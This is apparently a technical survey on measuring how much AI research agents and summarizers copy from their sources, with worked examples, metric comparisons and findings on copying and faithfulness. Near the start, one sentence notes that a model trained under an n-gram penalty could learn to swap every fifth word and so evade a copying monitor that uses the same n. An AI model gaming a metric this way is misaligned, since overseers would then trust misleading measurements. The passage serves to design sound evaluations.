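Suppose a report copies this 20-word sentence (invented) and replaces every fifth word:

> Source: The government plans to close three small hospitals in rural districts and move their doctors to clinics that lack staff.

> Report: The government plans to shut three small hospitals in country districts and move their physicians to clinics that lack personnel.

Most readers would still call the second sentence copied. The changes leave four fragments of four words each, which affects the metrics very differently:

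| Metric | Exact copy | Every fifth word replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, no minimum length | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Coverage, five-word minimum | 1.0 | 0 |
| Density | 20 | 3.2 |
| Novel bigrams | 0% | 37% |
| Novel 5-grams | 0% | 100% |
| Longest common substring | 20 words | 4 words |
| Longest common subsequence | 20 words | 16 words |

The share of novel 5-grams moves from one end of the scale to the other because every window of five words now contains a replacement. Replacing every fourth word would do the same to 4-grams. A model trained with a penalty on n-grams could learn to do this, so monitoring copying with the same n that the penalty uses is risky. Plain coverage and the subsequence ratio barely change, but they are also the two metrics that were high for the unrelated stadium sentence. Within a single sentence, low 5-gram overlap combined with a high subsequence ratio is therefore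 a useful sign of light rewording.

### Tolerating edits and combining scores

Allowing a limited number of changes in each match can also catch edited copies. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) uses it to locate passages that a language model has copied with slight changes. It accepts a match if the distance is at most 15 percent of the passage's length and no more than 10 tokens. Larger limits made the search much slower and brought little or no benefit. If each word is one token, this test would miss the hospital sentence, because it has four changes and the limit for 20 tokens is three.

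*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) measures how much of a text someone could piece together from the web. Its search program counts exact matches of at least five words. It also counts phrases with similar meaning, which it finds by comparing numerical representations of the words, so it could match "plans to shut three small" with "plans to close three small". The final score adds up the results for minimum lengths from 5 to 12 words.

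Dreyer and colleagues combine several kinds of overlap into one abstractiveness score, called MINT:

$$\text{MINT} = 1 - \text{hmean}(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4, \text{lcsr})$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of n-grams that occur in the source, or one minus the novel n-gram ratio, and lcsr is the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the text's length. MINT leaves out density because density has no upper limit. The harmonic mean (hmean) stays close to the lowest of its values and would be undefined or zero for a text with no shared 4-grams, so MINT adjusts the counts slightly. Without that adjustment, the tariff report scores 0.39 if source A alone supplies the subsequence. The reworded hospital sentence scores 0.53, against 0 for the exact copy. MINT is convenient for ranking systems, but a change in the score doesn't show whether a system copies shorter passages or just swaps more words.

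Other researchers keep the scores separate. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which is about copyright risk, uses six, including the longest shared substring in words and in characters, the total length of copied spans of at least six words, and a subsequence score. Its word-based metrics cover only the first 100 words of a text, so they would miss nearly all of a research report. Another of the six estimates Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct trigrams found in both texts divided by the number found in either. This measure also suits texts of similar length. A 300-word report copied in full from a 10,000-word page would score only about 0.03, because most of the page's trigrams are not in the report.

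### What embedding similarity adds

None of these scores can detect a free paraphrase or a translation. Embedding similarity can help because it doesn't require shared words. An encoder model turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the cosine similarity of two vectors is near 1 when they point in almost the same direction. A multilingual encoder can also match a report's sentence to a source in another language.

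However, the score reflects wording as well as meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested nine encoder setups on pairs of sentences that varied separately in meaning and in shared words. He measured how often a pair of one kind would score above a pair of the other, where 0.5 is chance. All nine setups scored at least 0.975 at separating high word overlap from low, but 0.44 to 0.815 at separating pairs that gave the same decision from pairs that gave different ones. In one instruction, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" produced a version with a similarity of 0.96 to the original. The two strongest encoders did better, at 0.79 to 0.90, at telling reversals from paraphrases with equal word overlap. The test had only ten pairs of each kind per task and a single annotator, so the exact figures are uncertain.

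Other papers report the same problem. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed by two words had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that negation misled embedding models in 29 percent of cases. A search test on legal texts in *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* also suggests that wording affects what embedding models find. The query and the cited passage shared 56 trigrams on average when both keyword search and an embedding model found the passage, but only 23 when keyword search alone found it.

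Embedding similarity's insensitivity to negation matters less for measuring copying than for checking facts, since a copied sentence with an added "not" is still mostly copied. The more serious limit is that an exact copy and a good paraphrase can both score close to 1, so embedding similarity can't replace a copy rate. It can still pick out sentences that are very similar to a source but share few of its words, which someone can then read for close paraphrase.

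### Comparing the metrics

| Metric | Detects | Misses or confuses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage with a minimum length | How much of the report consists of copied runs | Copies with frequent small changes | Low, with an index |
| Density | Long copied passages | Small edits look like a large fall in copying | Low, from the same fragments |
| Novel n-gram ratio | Shared phrases of a chosen length | Errors and inventions count as novel, and one change affects up to n n-grams | Low, with one lookup table per n |
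| Longest common substring | The longest copied passage | All other copying, and whether the passage is a marked quotation | Low, with a suffix index |
| Longest common subsequence | Copies with words added, dropped or replaced | Reordered text, and chance matches in long sources | High for whole reports, moderate for single sentences |
| Edit-tolerant matching | Lightly changed passages | Changes beyond the limit | Rises quickly with the limit |
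| MINT | Exact and lightly edited copying, in one score | Which kind of copying has changed | Mostly that of the subsequence |
| Embedding similarity | Possible paraphrases and translations | Copies look like paraphrases, and reversals look like agreement | An encoder has to process every sentence |

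## Applying the metrics to long reports with many sources

Coverage, density and the other metrics compare a report with a source pool. For the summary of a single news article, the pool is obvious. A research agent may have run dozens of searches and read summaries instead of pages, so someone has to reconstruct the pool before measuring anything. A careful measurement takes five steps:

1. Recover the text that the agent saw, from its logs if possible.
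2. Strip menus, notices and other boilerplate from the source pages, and citation markers and the reference list from the report.
3. Split the report into sentences and record which sources each one cites.
4. Match each sentence with one document at a time, marking every word that lies in a shared run of at least five words.
5. Combine the results for the sentences into figures for the report, and then for the agent.

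### Recovering the text the agent saw

The log contains the exact text that the search tools returned. A link in the finished report is a poor substitute because it doesn't show whether the agent read the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on short factual questions, using the model's own web search. In 53.6 percent of the cases where it searched, it opened no page and answered from the snippets. With the researchers' search tools and a fixed list of results, the same model did this in 9.9 percent of cases, and the figures for six open-weight setups ranged from 2.6 to 76.0 percent. Agents that write long reports may open more pages, but the citations alone don't show how many.

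Even when an agent opens a page, it may receive only part of the text. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes an agent whose web pages first go through an extraction prompt containing the page's text and the agent's goal. Multi-agent systems add more steps. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies three open-source systems in which one agent condenses the search results, another turns them into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

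Hirsch and colleagues check each agent's output for errors against that agent's own inputs, and the same approach would work for copying. Comparing the report with the notes shows how much the final writer copies, and comparing the notes with the source pages shows how much source wording the notes retain. In one of their experiments, the final writer received raw source snippets instead of notes. This change and an instruction to avoid uncited information raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points. Snippets also give the writer more source wording to copy, so a developer who makes this change should compare copy rates before and after.

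Readers can only compare a report with the pages it links to, so a copying rate meant for them should use the text of those pages, even if the agent's log contains summaries. Someone without access to the log has to download the cited pages, as *ReportBench* (2025) does to check cited statements. It is best to download them on the day the agent writes the report and to keep the copies. When Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and colleagues built the news dataset described in *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020), they asked the Internet Archive to save every linked article that it didn't already have.

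### Cleaning the pages and the report

A downloaded page contains cookie notices, menus and teasers for other articles. Agents rarely copy this text, but it makes the pool larger and adds chance matches. A teaser can also make a sentence seem to come from the wrong page, and an advertisement in the middle of a paragraph can split a copied run in two.

The cleaning rules have to suit the type of document. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared more than 26,000 scientific papers with earlier ones. They removed reference lists, affiliations, and licensing and funding notices, and used only passages between 15 and 78 percent of the way through each paper. That range excludes a paper's front matter, but on a news page it would exclude the opening paragraphs, which often contain the sentences most worth copying. Some boilerplate will get through any filter. When Doron-Arad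 and Mossel had a language model check their 10,287 matches, it rejected 344 because at least one passage was a list of authors or references or otherwise had no scientific content.

The report needs cleaning too. A marker such as "[3]" in the middle of a sentence breaks a copied run unless the program removes it before matching. If the words of a sentence are a link, the program should delete the address and keep the words. It should also remove the reference list, because the list consists almost entirely of titles and names. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* describes a test in which three manuscripts written by language models were run through iThenticate, a commercial plagiarism checker. Their similarity scores were 37, 21 and 25 percent with bibliographies included, and 26, 19 and 14 percent without.

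### Linking sentences to their sources

Onweller and colleagues' program for extracting citations recognizes numbered references, footnotes and web links, expands a range such as "[1-3]" into three sources, and merges repeated addresses. Developers who control the report's format can make extraction easier. *Dr.Credit* prompts its agent to put tags around the exact words that a source supports, so a program doesn't have to infer where a citation applies.

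Sentences without a citation need a rule for assigning them sources. Suppose a report reads "The bridge closed in March 2019 [1]. It reopened fourteen months later." Onweller and colleagues' rule passes citations back only to earlier sentences, so the second sentence has no source. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, uses a language model to find the earlier sentences that an uncited sentence depends on and gives it their citations, so the second sentence would inherit source 1. Using both rules is sensible for measuring copying, since an extra candidate source does little harm when matches need at least five words.

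Han and colleagues leave some claims out of their fact check, including structural ones and those with no identifiable support. A copy rate should include them, because an agent can copy a transition or an unsupported opinion as easily as a fact. Evaluators also have to state which sentences the rate covers. If 60 of a report's 100 sentences are cited, and 30 sentences are copied, all of them cited, the rate is 50 percent of cited sentences but 30 percent of all sentences.

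### Choosing the source pool

Each sentence can be compared with the sources it cites, all the pages cited anywhere in the report, or everything the agent retrieved. This choice matters a lot for the tariff sentence, which contains eleven consecutive words from source A, on import prices, and some shorter phrases from source B, on employment.

| Source pool | Coverage | Coverage, three-word minimum | Density |
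|---|---|---|---|
| Source B | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Source A | 0.65 | 0.55 | 6.15 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.70 | 6.75 |

If the sentence cites only source B, its coverage of 0.50 suggests a lot of copying, but half of the ten matching words are stray ones, such as "by" and "in the", from the part of the sentence about prices. The three-word minimum removes them and leaves a rate of 0.15. This rate is low even though most of the sentence is copied, because the long run comes from a source the sentence doesn't cite.

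Comparing a sentence with its own citation shows whether readers who follow the link will find the same wording. Comparing it with all the cited pages shows how much wording the report shares with sources it credits somewhere. Only a comparison with the full set of retrieved texts can reveal copying from pages the report never mentions, so that set is the best choice for the main copy rate when the log is available. Without the log, all the cited pages together are the next best choice.

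All three rates are worth calculating because the differences between them point to specific problems. If a copied run appears in another cited page but not in the sentence's own source, the citation is probably wrong or incomplete. If the run appears only in an uncited page, the report has copied it without credit. *EvidenT* describes an automatic correction based on this idea. When an extracted passage shares no phrases (usually of five words) with the document it cites, the program searches the other retrieved documents. If more than 70 percent of the passage's phrases occur in one of them, the program changes the citation to that document.

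Comparing a report only with the works it cites can miss a lot of overlap. Doron-Arad and Mossel found a citation link for only 5.3 percent of the pairs of papers that contained similar passages. They excluded passages that shared five consecutive words, so their figure describes similar content rather than copying, and people wrote many of the papers before language models were common. A research agent cites more of what it reads, but the pages it reads and doesn't cite still need checking.

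### Pool size and a control pool

A larger pool of sources produces more matches even if the agent doesn't copy more. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues started with summaries of about 30 words, which had 1.2 linked articles each on average, and added related articles until the average was 235. Coverage rose as they added articles, but long copied runs were still less common than in Multi-News.

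A minimum fragment length reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose each page has a 0.05 percent chance of containing a certain five-word phrase by coincidence, independently of the other pages. The chance of at least one match is then about 1 percent for a pool of 20 pages and about 9.5 percent for a pool of 200. An agent that reads ten times as many pages would therefore appear to copy more even if it didn't.

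Doron-Arad and Mossel controlled for pool size in scientific papers by comparing each one with a fixed number of earlier papers, 3,000 for each field and year. Applying this directly to agents would mean dropping retrieved pages at random, including some that the agent copied from. A control pool could correct for pool size without losing those pages. It would contain pages on the same topic that the agent neither retrieved nor cited, with the same total word count as the real pool. This proposed method is not established for research reports.

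The program would match the report against both pools the same way. Suppose 32 percent of the report's words lie in runs of five or more words shared with the retrieved pages, and 6 percent in runs shared with the control pages. The agent can't have copied from the control pages during its research, so the 6 percent estimates how much overlap comes from names, stock phrases and chance. Subtracting it gives a rough corrected rate of 26 percent. The phrases that match the control pages are also worth reading, because the same phrases will produce false matches with the retrieved pages.

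Control pages from a different field would make the background overlap seem too small. As a check, Doron-Arad and Mossel compared papers on bioinformatics with papers on climate change and found almost no similar passages. Older papers on the same topic gave substantially more.

One way to find control pages is to repeat the agent's searches and take results ranked below the ones it received. Near copies of retrieved pages must be removed first, or real copying will look like background overlap. A report may also match a control page because the model memorized a well-known passage in training. Long matches with control pages therefore need to be checked separately.

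### Why long reports need sentence-level figures

Some metrics fall toward zero as a report gets longer, even when all of its text is copied. For example, if a 2,000-word report consists of 100 sentences of 20 words, each copied whole from a different place, two of the four metrics below are close to their minimum when computed on the whole text.

| Metric | Whole report | Each sentence separately |
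|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Density | 20 | 20 |
| Normalized density | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Longest match, as a share of the text | 0.01 | 1.0 |

A copied 20-word run is only 1 percent of a 2,000-word report, so it has little effect on a score for the whole report. Calculating normalized density and the longest-match share for each sentence avoids this problem and makes reports of different lengths comparable.

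Rules designed to find longer copied passages would also find nothing in this example report, where every copied passage is a single sentence of 20 words. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether papers are new, looks for overlapping passages of at least 30 words and labels them as direct copies or paraphrases. Doron-Arad and Mossel's test for shared wording starts from identical runs of eight words and keeps only passages of 80 words or more. These limits are reasonable for finding large-scale reuse between two papers.

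Agents that copy in different ways can still have the same average over the sentences. In one report, 30 of 100 equally long sentences are copied whole and the rest are new. In another, every sentence has a copied run of six words out of 20. Both have a coverage of 0.30. With Pham and colleagues' cutoff of half the words in a sentence, 30 percent of the sentences in the first report count as copied, and none in the second.

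Doron-Arad and Mossel found that the average share of a paper's text that resembled recent work roughly tripled between 2015–2020 and 2025, to 1.3 percent. Most of the increase came from more papers having a similar passage, while the amount in each affected paper changed comparatively little. It is therefore useful to report the two equivalent figures for an agent, which are the share of reports with any copied sentences and the share of copied sentences in those reports.

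Very short sentences need care because a five-word name makes up most of a seven-word sentence. Matching within sentences splits a copied paragraph into pieces, so the longest match should come from a separate pass over the whole report. The margin of error for a comparison between two agents should be based on the number of reports rather than the number of sentences. Sentences in the same report share a topic and sources, and an agent that copies one may well copy the next. Doron-Arad and Mossel calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole papers, and the same method would work here with whole reports.

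### Quotations, names and fixed terms

Some shared wording is legitimate, and the simplest way to deal with it is to publish two rates. One counts all copied words. The other covers only unmarked copying and follows these rules:

| Type of text | Treatment in the rate for unmarked copying |
|---|---|
| Quotation in quotation marks that matches a source | Leave out, and give the share of quoted words separately |
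| Names, titles of works, fixed technical terms | Keep in the text, but don't count them toward the minimum length |
| Numbers, dates and units | Same as for names |
| Defined terms in a law | Same as for names |
| Whole clauses or provisions of a law | Count as copied unless the report marks them as quotations |

The program should exclude quoted words from both the count of copied words and the total. If a 1,000-word report has 400 quoted words and 300 words copied without quotation marks, the copied share is then 300 of 600 words, or 50 percent, rather than 30 percent. The program should leave a marker in place of each quotation so that the words on either side aren't joined into a false match. It should also check each quotation against the source, because altered words in quotation marks shouldn't be excluded.

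Names stay in the text because deleting them would also put words side by side that were not adjacent in the original. A fragment counts only if it has at least five words that are not on the list of names and terms. "The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its" doesn't count because only three of its eight words ("the," "published" and "its") are not on the list.

Lists of names don't cover stock phrases. *Project Alexandria* (2025) used language models to extract facts from scientific papers, then compared the extracted text with the originals. Most of the identical eleven-word runs were filler phrases common in scientific writing. Eleven words is already a long match, so raising the minimum length wouldn't have solved the problem. A control pool would help, since filler phrases also occur in pages that the agent never read.

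Exclusions can change the size of a trend. In machine learning papers, Doron-Arad and Mossel found that similarity in 2025 was 3.41 times its earlier level, but 2.78 times after they filtered out generic passages. The list of exclusions should therefore stay the same throughout a comparison.

### Missing pages, translations, tables and duplicates

Some cited pages won't load, and Onweller and colleagues list deleted pages, paywalls, blocks on automated visitors and timeouts as the main causes. Only one link in 2,159 failed for GPT-5.4, compared with 19.2 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. If a program treats missing pages as pages without matches, the copy rate will be too low. With a true rate of 30 percent and a fifth of the pages missing, it would report 24 percent. The total should exclude sentences whose sources are unavailable, and their number should appear next to the rate.

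A page that loads may have changed since the agent read it, or the program may retrieve only part of it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked 98,020 claims from the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The retrieved source text did not address 7.0 percent of them. Some of those claims may have had no basis, and others may have come from text that the program didn't retrieve. Missing text also makes copying look like original writing, so copy metrics need the whole page. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters (roughly 800 English words) when judging their relevance, and a cut like this would hide anything copied from further down.

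If a page is in another language, the program could translate it into the report's language before matching. Two translations of a sentence rarely use exactly the same words, so a five-word minimum would miss many copies. The longest common subsequence within each sentence is a better choice, but the result will still be rough. It should be reported separately from the main rate, along with the number of sentences that rely on foreign-language pages.

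Tables also need their own count. Most cells have fewer than five words, so a report could copy a whole table without producing a match. If the program reads each row as a sentence, the result depends on whether the report keeps the source's column order. Counting the rows whose labels and numbers all appear together in one source table avoids both problems. Doron-Arad and Mossel skipped passages in which more than a quarter of the words were numbers, a simple way to keep table remnants out of a count for prose.

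Many websites publish text from news agencies and press offices unchanged. A copied word should count once, however many pages contain it. Identifying the page it was copied from is harder, since the agent may have read a story on one site and cited it on another. Grouping near-identical pages and treating each group as one source keeps such a citation from looking wrong.

### Copy rates of current systems

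The research literature of 2025 and 2026 seems to contain no copy rates for the long reports of deep research agents. The closest figures are for shorter answers that language models write from retrieved documents. *EvidenT* reports the share of phrases in such answers that also occur in the cited documents, based on about 500 questions from a company's employees.

| Model and method | Single words | 5-grams | 10-grams |
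|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted to cite | 0.733 | 0.331 | 0.292 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to cite | 0.887 | 0.436 | 0.324 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with EvidenT | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with EvidenT | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.979 |

The EvidenT rows are close to 1 because that system builds its answers from passages it extracts word for word. The prompted models had no such restriction, but the larger one still shared almost a third of its ten-word phrases with the documents, which suggests it copied whole clauses. When the prompt required a citation after every sentence, the larger model scored 0.431 for 5-grams and 0.328 for 10-grams, almost the same as without that requirement.

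Pham and colleagues measured a similar figure before training, 38.8 percent of words copied, but they used a different metric, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculated fragment coverage and density for six models' answers to 839 questions and plotted the distributions in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*.

None of these numbers can be used as an estimate of a current agent's copy rate. The Llama models are much older than today's leading systems, and company documents contain instructions and policies that an assistant has good reason to repeat exactly. A long report also draws on more sources and has more room for the agent's own connecting text, which could lower the rate.

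*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives some evidence of light rewording in long reports, noting that research agents often rely on a few sources and repeat their content in several sections with superficial changes in phrasing. The paper uses a language model to compare a report's paragraphs with each other, which measures repetition within the report but not copying from the sources. ReportBench already downloads each cited page and uses a language model to find the passage that best supports each cited statement, so measuring copying by counting the words that the statement and passage share would take little extra work.

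## How copy rates relate to factual support

If a report takes a sentence word for word from the page it cites, the page should support that sentence. Long and colleagues rely on this idea when they describe copied text as direct evidence of faithfulness. Researchers call a text faithful when its source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right. The full argument that copying makes a report reliable has three premises:

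1. The copied words carry a claim that the source makes.
2. The claim keeps its meaning in its new place in the report.
3. The source is right.

If a statement reports a source's claim without changing its meaning, the source supports the statement. Citation precision and recall measure only this support. Whether the statement is true also depends on whether the source is accurate.

### Claims assembled from copied words

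Real summaries, like the invented sentence about foreign exporters, can take every word from their sources and still make a claim that isn't in them. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, give an example from a news summarizer: "The world's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." According to the article, the woman was born on that date and died a few weeks after her 117th birthday. The sentence joins a six-word fragment and a four-word fragment from the article, so its coverage is 1.0 and its density is (36 + 16) / 10 = 5.2. With a five-word minimum, its coverage is still 0.6, enough to count as copied under Pham and colleagues' test.

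To see how errors relate to copying, Durmus and colleagues compared five summarizers trained on CNN/Daily Mail, XSum or both. They set aside sentences that copied all or an unbroken part of a source sentence, because they expected nearly all of these to be faithful. Crowd workers filtered out nonsensical sentences, then checked 200 of the remaining sentences from each system against the article.

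| Training data | System | Novel trigrams | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | See and colleagues' copying network | 13% | 70% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | FastRL | 50% | 68% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BottomUp | 42% | 64% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | BertSum | 39% | 95% |
| XSum | See and colleagues' copying network | 97% | 40% |
| XSum | TConv | 99% | 39% |
| XSum | BertSum | 98% | 61% |

Across all seven rows, the correlation between novel trigrams and faithfulness is −0.73, which fits the idea that errors rise as copying falls. But nearly all of this correlation comes from the gap between the two datasets. Among the four systems trained on CNN/Daily Mail, the correlation is 0.02, and BertSum used three times as many novel trigrams as the copying network while making far fewer errors. The datasets also differ in more than wording. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*,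 avoided XSum because almost 77 percent of its reference summaries contain hallucinations, meaning information that the article doesn't support. Systems trained on such summaries learn to invent details as well as to reword.

These error rates come from small networks from 2017 to 2019 and don't show how often current agents make errors. The warning about word overlap is more likely to still apply. Durmus and colleagues also used standard measures to score individual sentences by the words and phrases they shared with the article. These scores had a correlation with faithfulness of only 0.12 to 0.13 on CNN/Daily Mail, and no significant correlation on XSum. The correlation would probably have been higher if they had not excluded exact copies. But for partly copied sentences, the amount of shared wording did little to predict whether the article supported them.

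### Copied sentences in a new place

Copying whole sentences prevents errors like the wrong date of death, but a copied sentence can still mislead if its meaning depends on the text around it. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, looked for such problems in summaries made only of extracted sentences or parts of sentences. They ran 16 systems on 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and two annotators labeled each of the 1,600 summaries.

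One article was about an Indian army expedition to Mount Everest. Its opening made three points in this order:

1. Most climbers who try to reach the summit don't succeed.
2. They do leave their trash, thousands of pounds of it.
3. "That's why" an army team plans to climb the mountain and collect waste.

One system copied the sentences for points 1 and 3 and left out the point about trash. In the summary, "that's why" refers to the climbers' failure, so the army seems to be collecting waste because most people don't reach the top. A judge who checked each sentence separately against the article would probably pass both, because the false claim is in the link between them. The summary needs new wording to be correct, and replacing "that's why" with, for example, "Because climbers leave so much trash" would make it more faithful while lowering the copy rate.

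Another system extracted parts of sentences from the same article. It placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the peak. The two fragments are six and five words long, so coverage is 1.0 even if only copied fragments of at least five words count.

Zhang and colleagues found at least one problem in 30.3 percent of the summaries. They sorted the problems into five types, and a summary could have more than one.

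| Problem | Summaries affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% | The article no longer supports the text |
| Such a word refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 15.4% | The meaning is unclear |
| A linking word or part of a sentence connects to the wrong text | 1.1% | The article no longer supports the text |
| A linking word or part of a sentence lacks the text it needs | 10.7% | The meaning is unclear |
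| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% | Readers get a wrong impression |

Most of the 30.3 percent of summaries with problems left readers guessing what a word referred to. The two types of problem that make the text unsupported affected at most 5.1 percent of the summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 30 percent of abstractive summaries of articles in the same dataset were unsupported by those articles. The studies used different systems and annotators, but the gap is large enough to suggest that copying whole sentences prevented many outright errors.

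A dropped qualification is harder to classify. The invented source B in the tariff example reads "Employment in the protected plants grew by two percent before falling back." If a report copies only the first nine words, the source supports the sentence, but a reader will think the jobs lasted. The closest of the five types is misleading selection. In a similar case from Worledge and colleagues' tests, a quoted answer presented an exam statement as law.

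The system that took the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, since those sentences usually belong together. Two systems that chose the text that best matched the human summary, often from the middle of the article, had the most. A research agent also takes material from the middle of pages and puts it in a new order. Unlike these extractors, it can replace a pronoun with a name as it writes, so its error rate could be much lower.

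Existing metrics mostly missed these problems. Zhang and colleagues compared five of them with the number of problem types that annotators found in each summary, and the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.37. Their own metric, which checks references, linking words and tone separately, reached 0.54. Today's language-model judges may do better than the older metrics, but even a perfect judge can't find a false link between two sentences if it is given only one sentence and its source at a time.

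### Closeness to sources in search engines

The news systems didn't cite anything, so Liu and colleagues' study of four search engines is more relevant to reports with citations. They sent 1,450 questions to each engine in early 2023. When annotators found that a cited page supported a statement at least in part, they pasted in the supporting sentences. Liu and colleagues then compared the statement with those sentences using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for shared word sequences. Annotators also rated on a five-point scale how helpful and informative each answer was.

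| System | Similarity (BLEU) | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |
| perplexity.ai | 22.3 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |

Similarity and citation precision have a correlation of 0.80. Liu and colleagues conclude that some engines may have higher precision largely because they copy or closely paraphrase their sources. Precision and perceived utility have a correlation of −0.96, and the researchers hypothesize that copied statements are well supported but often don't address the question.

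The correlation between similarity and precision depends heavily on one of the four systems. Bing Chat had by far the highest similarity and precision, and without it the correlation is about −0.4. Similarity had almost no correlation with citation recall (0.03), and perplexity.ai, the engine whose wording was furthest from its sources, had the highest recall.

The similarity scores also cover only statements with at least partial support. They measure how closely an engine followed its sources in those statements, but not whether its copied statements were supported more often than its reworded ones. Testing that would require comparing the two kinds of statement within each engine. The study makes it plausible that copying raised Bing Chat's precision. However, precision correlated negatively with utility, which is a reason not to treat it as a measure of overall quality.

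### Making the same model copy more

Long and colleagues started from a similar comparison, based on the coverage and density of six models' answers to 839 questions. The answers come from RAGTruth, a dataset whose annotations mark words that the given passages don't support. Models with higher coverage and density tended to have fewer marked words. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the models differ in ability as well as how much they copy.

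Their next experiment is more informative because it changes how much the same model copies. They tested three prompting methods:

- CP-Order has the model pick out relevant sentences and put them in order, without adding anything.
- CP-Link also has it write transitions of up to 15 words between the copied sentences.
- CP-Refine lets it write freely, while a second model asks for revisions until the answer copies enough.

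The baseline, called Attributed, was an instruction to answer strictly from the passages. Two automatic checkers scored how well the passages supported each answer. A language-model judge compared pairs of answers, looking for altered facts and for false links between unrelated statements. The table shows the average support score, followed by the judge's rating, which is higher when there are fewer hallucinations.

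| Model | Attributed | CP-Order | CP-Link | CP-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 / 1493 | 87.7 / 1509 | 89.3 / 1528 | 87.3 / 1546 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 / 1536 | 91.4 / 1542 | 82.0 / 1387 | 88.7 / 1550 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.5 / 1502 | 91.7 / 1557 | 86.8 / 1449 | 90.5 / 1550 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 / 1477 | 91.0 / 1573 | 80.5 / 1390 | 88.9 / 1583 |

All three methods raised the support scores for every model, which is good evidence that more copying leads to more support when the passages contain the answer. But the judge rated CP-Link below the baseline on three of the four models, likely because its transitions connect sentences that were not connected in the source, as in the Everest summary. A developer who looked only at support scores would have missed this problem.

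Long and colleagues then trained models on 365 questions to make the copying answer in each pair more likely. The trained version of Llama-3-8B had a median coverage of 0.84 and a median density of 10.5, compared with 0.55 and 2.7 for the original model with the Attributed prompt. On questions that required several steps of reasoning from unaltered passages, average accuracy across three trained models rose from 84.5 to 94.4 percent.

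Copying explains only part of that gain. Where a correct answer was available, Long and colleagues appended it to the preferred response and wrong answers to the rejected copying responses. Without this step, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. A version trained without any copying responses also did worse than the full method, so copying did contribute.

A method can copy heavily and still often miss the expected answer. CoCoLex, an earlier method that pushes a model toward the source's words as it writes, had a median coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50. In a test where models reasoned before answering, only 17.9 percent of its responses contained the expected answer, compared with 34.2 percent for the Attributed prompt.

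The effect of training also depends on how clearly the source answers the question. On medical questions where experts had independently agreed on the answer, training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 76.8 to 84.6 percent. On questions where the experts had first disagreed, accuracy fell from 46.4 to 44.9 percent. Long and colleagues suggest that the passages for those questions may contain no fragment that settles the answer. Research reports often address such questions, so the gains on clear questions may not carry over to reports.

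### When the source is wrong

A model that follows its sources more closely also repeats more of their errors. Long and colleagues tested this with FaithEval, whose passages contain statements that contradict established facts. An answer counts as correct if it matches the false one in the passage. The trained Llama-3-8B scored 92.8 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for the Attributed prompt and a reported 47.5 percent for GPT-4o.

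A high score is useful if the passages are a company's own policies, which the assistant should follow even when they differ from common practice. An agent that reads the open web and behaves the same way would repeat what a false page says more than nine times in ten. Long and colleagues acknowledge that copying can reproduce errors in the source. They told their judge to assume that the passages were correct, so its ratings measure only whether the passages support the answer.

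Liu and colleagues make the same distinction between verifiability, which lets readers check a statement against its source, and factuality. Suppose sources support 90 percent of a report's statements, and one in ten of those repeats a source's error. Then 81 percent of the statements are both supported and true. Copying everything from the same sources might raise support to 100 percent, but only 90 percent of the statements would be true. To raise that share, the agent would have to choose more accurate pages or compare them with each other.

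### The control curve

Since copying alone can raise support, a fair comparison of two systems has to account for how much each one copies. Ladhak and colleagues developed a way to do this for short summaries. They first measure how faithful ordinary systems are at different levels of copying, and then ask whether a new system is more faithful than an ordinary one that copies equally often. The procedure has five steps:

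1. Calculate the coverage of every human-written summary in the training data, and sort the examples into four groups from lowest to highest coverage.
2. Train the same language model separately on each group, without any method for improving faithfulness. This gives four control models that copy to different degrees.
3. Have each control model summarize the same 200 articles, and ask three people per summary whether the article supports it.
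4. Plot each control model's faithfulness against its coverage and connect the points. The line is the control curve.
5. Plot the new system on the same graph. It counts as an improvement only if it lies above the curve.

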